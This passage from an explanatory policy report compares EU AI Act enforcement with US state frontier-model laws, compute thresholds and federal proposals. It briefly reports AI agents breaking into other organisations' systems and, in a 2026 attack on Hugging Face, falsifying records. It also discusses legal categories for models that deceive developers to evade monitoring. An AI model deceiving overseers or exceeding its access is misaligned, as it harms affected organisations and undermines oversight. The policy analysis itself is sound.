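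Incident reports have the same weakness, since the company decides whether an event was serious. So do safety tests, which the company mostly runs itself or arranges with evaluators it chooses. The Commission has some independent sources. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) says that employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool and that companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider. The power to examine a model directly would be a much stronger check if the AI Office has enough people who can use it.

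The Commission's case for cooperation starts with the companies knowing more than it does. Its guidelines promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encouraged providers to talk to officials informally while still training a model, so that problems come up before release. The Commission also pointed out that outside evaluation of models was a young field whose methods might be inconsistent. Fining a company for failing a test whose methods are still unsettled would teach the industry little and lead companies to volunteer less information. A developer will also bring every future model to the same office, which gives it some of the reasons for candour that Parrillo found in American banks.

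Virkkunen used the same logic in August when she explained that some providers had received no questions about safety because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. This rewards openness, but the companies that are best at keeping in touch may also receive the least formal scrutiny. Informal contact had not been enough in the autumn cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, and both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Euronews, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

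## American frontier-model laws and proposals for filling them in

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's duties for model developers, but three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. All three laws are binding and carry penalties, but they leave the choice of safety measures to each company. Only New York's gives an agency a general power to add detail by regulation.

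### Who has to do what

The laws share most of their wording, which comes from California. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

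The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

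Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in each model's report, and regularly tell officials about risks from the models it uses internally.

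| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
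| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to write regulations | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | General | No general power |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for failing to report.

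Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Illinois went furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state was the first to require an independent audit.

New York's original bill applied to models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New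 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's. But the California text is no more specific about what makes a model safe, so any extra detail will have to come from the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers.

### Each company writes its own standard

A large developer that breaks its own framework violates state law. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. None of the three laws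 sets a minimum level of safety.

Suppose two companies write about biological weapons. Company A promises to test each new model on 100 volunteers without scientific training, and to withhold the model if volunteers who use it complete a laboratory task at least twice as often as those who do not. Company B promises to assess biological risk by appropriate methods and to consider the results before release. Both have covered the topic. If A releases a model that doubles the success rate, it has broken the law. If B releases an identical model after a short internal discussion, the attorney general would struggle to show a violation. The more precise promise therefore carries more legal risk, which gives A's lawyers a reason to recommend B's wording.

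A could also lower its standard openly. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. Publication still helps, because employees, customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks and notice when one becomes weaker. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

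A company also proposes its own plan for changes to an AI device under FDA rules. The FDA can refuse a plan whose pass marks are too low, but no state official can refuse a framework. The states still ask more of AI companies than NHTSA asked of self-driving car developers, who could decline to publish a safety assessment.

Illinois's audits do not remove the difference between A and B. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor would probably catch A's broken promise, but B has promised too little for an audit to find a violation. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither must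 have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The penalties are small compared with the companies' revenues. The smallest company that can face a penalty has annual revenue of $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit over a broken safety promise than about the penalty.

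### Who can add detail

California's legislature left regulators almost no detail to fill in. The Office of Emergency Services may write regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting standards as equivalent to the state's. New York's new office may adopt any regulations needed to implement the Act, and may consider extra reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. It could probably specify how much detail a framework needs, which might catch Company B. Its authority to require a minimum test result would be weaker, because the Act requires companies to describe their safeguards but sets no standard for whether those safeguards are adequate.

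The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what an agency might need to clarify. SB 53 was the only one of the three laws then in force. Under it, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but there is no sign that the damage approached the $1 billion threshold. The remaining category is a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

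The agents' falsified records might fit, but the category excludes behaviour that a test was "designed to elicit", and lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's hacking test was designed to elicit deception as well as hacking. They could also disagree about how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the law applies only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The California office cannot settle any of these points by regulation. The New York office could settle at least the first two for its own law, which uses the same definition.

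The laws also let guidance become binding in an unusual way. California and New York can recognise a federal statute, regulation or guidance document as a standard that developers may declare they will follow in place of the state's reporting rules. Once a developer makes that declaration, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law, even if no federal official could enforce it. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole Act this way, provided that the federal document also requires comparable independent audits. The Illinois agency lists the accepted documents on its website.

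### Congress and the White House

Federal action could displace all of these arrangements. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Alston & Bird noted. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, but an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can.

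On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state laws on AI development for three years, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

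Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, and the Democrats did so within hours of its release. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The proposed audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois. But if a three-year override reached the frontier laws and began in January 2027, it would suspend New York's law as it came into force and Illinois's a year before its first audits. Neither state would learn how its law worked until 2030. If Congress were slow to write the federal standards, developers might spend much of that time under neither set of rules.

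A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. By early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed either measure.

Meanwhile, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The statement comes from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which argues for replacing such interventions with legislation. If ARI is right, federal officials can block a release even when the developer had no rule or guidance document to consult beforehand.

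### How the 10^26 threshold is ageing

The threshold of 10^26 operations was originally temporary. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on powerful models and told the Commerce Department to define those models and update the definition regularly. The order set the threshold at 10^26 until the department did so, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. In 2024, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues described the order in *From Principles to Rules* as covering systems more advanced than any then in existence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three state legislatures then wrote its temporary threshold into statute.

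Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether a law will apply. But compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If, hypothetically, they needed a third as much each year as the year before, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. That is under 4 percent of the state threshold and also below the EU's.

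In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026). He also wrote that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. An outsider who relied on those estimates would have thought that the state laws covered models that they do not.

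The comparison is valid only if Kaplan's figure covers the same training that the state laws count. Those laws add together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer, so a figure for the original run alone would be too low. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes the later training. If so, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" in any of the three states.

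Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. A reply to the same post pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may be above the threshold. One model above the threshold brings a company under the laws, but most duties then apply only to its frontier models.

| Release | Compute | Total under the state laws | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
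| First | 4 × 10^25 for the original run, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Second, built on the first | 4 × 10^25 of further reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Third, trained from scratch with better methods | 5 × 10^25 for the original run, 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |

The third release may be the most capable of the three, but its compute count reset because the company started over. The company must publish a risk assessment for the second model but not for the third. The state laws also do not mention compute that a company uses on a larger model whose answers serve as training data, so the company could arguably leave that compute out of its count.

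California's whistleblower protection is broader, covering employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of its compute. Such an employee could therefore report a danger from the third release with legal protection, although the company would have no duty to report it to the state.

No state agency can change the statutory threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. New York's office can suggest changes in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029. New York's general power to write regulations does not change this, because a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change its threshold by delegated act.

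California's recommendations will be hard to write because the department must aim for a definition that tracks the frontier but is also simple, usable by companies before training and verifiable by outsiders. A lower compute threshold is simple and predictable, but it might cover smaller companies with ordinary models and would soon need lowering again. A test of a model's abilities tracks the frontier better, but a company may not know the result until it has trained the model. Even if the department recommended a new threshold on time, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and New York and Illinois would have to pass their own bills to keep the definitions aligned.

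Kaplan considered a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on loss and not cross them until it could better understand and monitor its models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in methods. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss abilities that a model gains at that stage. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but that any system of limits would have to address its drawbacks.

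### Whom the law should cover

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a legislature write a broad definition of a frontier model into statute, and that an agency write a more detailed definition by regulation and update it as the technology changes. A statutory definition is harder to challenge in court than a regulatory one and has more democratic legitimacy.

California nearly did something similar with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. The version the state senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, but it let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. SB 1047 would therefore have been easier to update than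 SB 53, which replaced it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the company instead of the model. A law would apply to developers based on a company characteristic, such as spending on AI research and development, and would govern how they manage risk as a whole. Kaplan's figures strengthen the case for this approach, because a company would not escape its duties by training more efficiently. The state laws already use company size to decide who must write a framework, but they limit the framework to models above the compute threshold.

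ARI's blueprint combines the two approaches. It would apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually define frontier models by their abilities.

The third release in the example, at 9 × 10^25 operations, would fare differently under these approaches.

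| Approach | Would it cover the third release? |
|---|---|
| The three state laws | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Yes, if the company could expect it to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations |
| SB 1047, final version | Only if the state agency had lowered the threshold and training had cost more than $100 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Yes, if the company is large enough |
| ARI's blueprint | Probably not until the regulator lowers the threshold |

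The main problem with the Institute's approach is that an agency may not use its power to update its rules, as NHTSA's ten-year delay over the foot-brake requirement shows. The Institute also warns that the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference and become more suspicious of regulations with large economic effects that Congress did not clearly authorise. A deadline for each review would help, but an agency can meet it by deciding to change nothing.

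Regulating by company size has a different weakness, because a small company can produce a dangerous model. It might train a model cheaply to imitate a larger one, or remove the safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the greatest risks currently come from a handful of large developers and that a narrow law is easier to enforce. That is a good reason to start with large companies, but it becomes weaker as models of a given ability become cheaper to build.

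### Who should write the safety standard

Better definitions would bring Company B's models under the law but would not strengthen the company's framework. On the content of the duties, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, and add specific rules as safety practices mature. For each requirement, they ask how specific it should be and who should specify it. The answers can differ within one law. A deadline for reporting incidents can be a precise rule from the start, while a required method for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon might be out of date within a year.

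Their preference for principles rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that lawmakers who reject some of them may prefer more rules:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
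- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The fifth and sixth assumptions are in tension, because an official who lacks the expertise to write a test for biological risk may also be unable to recognise a bad one. Schuett and colleagues therefore support starting with principles only if regulators and outside experts provide close oversight, and they want governments to build regulators' capacity urgently. The American states adopted the flexibility without most of the oversight. Their officials receive documents and can sue over broken promises, but nobody has the job of judging whether a framework is good enough. British insurance sales showed the danger of principles without vigorous enforcement.

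It is also unclear how the states would move from principles to rules. Schuett and colleagues expect the approach to become more rule-based over time, but in California only the legislature could write the new rules, bill by bill, while the companies most experienced with the old arrangement lobbied to keep it.

ARI objects to the existing laws because it believes that if companies define safety for themselves, "there are no standards." It would put a federal regulator in charge from the start. The regulator would set binding minimum standards for every framework in five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would revise these standards regularly, drawing on companies' published practices, government testing and independent research. Companies could still write their own frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet the minimum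 standards.

Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal standards. They would test models, and a permanent team would examine each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. Once enough qualified firms existed, private auditors might take over much of the work of checking compliance, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves. In Illinois, by comparison, private auditors check whether a company follows its framework, but nobody checks whether the framework is adequate.

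ARI would leave stricter state laws in place. Following the federal rules would satisfy a state requirement only if those rules covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well, so Illinois could keep requiring more. The House draft would instead override state laws for three years. ARI would also end the federal system after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Other parts of the blueprint deal with speed. Companies would report on how far AI has taken over their own research, both quarterly and within four business days of a material change. They would have to disclose, for example, how much of the AI's output people check. A senior official could halt a model's development or use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

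The strongest objection is that the regulator may not be able to set good standards. ARI would not allow it to lower the level of safety from one cycle to the next, which would prevent a new administration from quietly weakening the standards. But if the risks are as poorly understood as Schuett and colleagues assume, some early standards will be wrong. A test that blocks safe models or measures the wrong thing would be hard to remove if somebody could argue that dropping it reduced safety. ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements as the science improves, provided that the margin of safety did not shrink, but the regulator may find that margin harder to measure than the original test was to write.

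The plan also needs many expert examiners, and the government would have to compete for them with the companies they examine. The EU has struggled to find enough staff for a narrower task. ARI proposes dedicated funding and special pay, but accepts that the government alone may not manage to examine every company continuously, so it leaves room for private auditors. A smaller federal team could still compare frameworks, identify the weakest and explain publicly what was missing. That would put some pressure on Company B, although B could ignore the criticism until the standards became binding.
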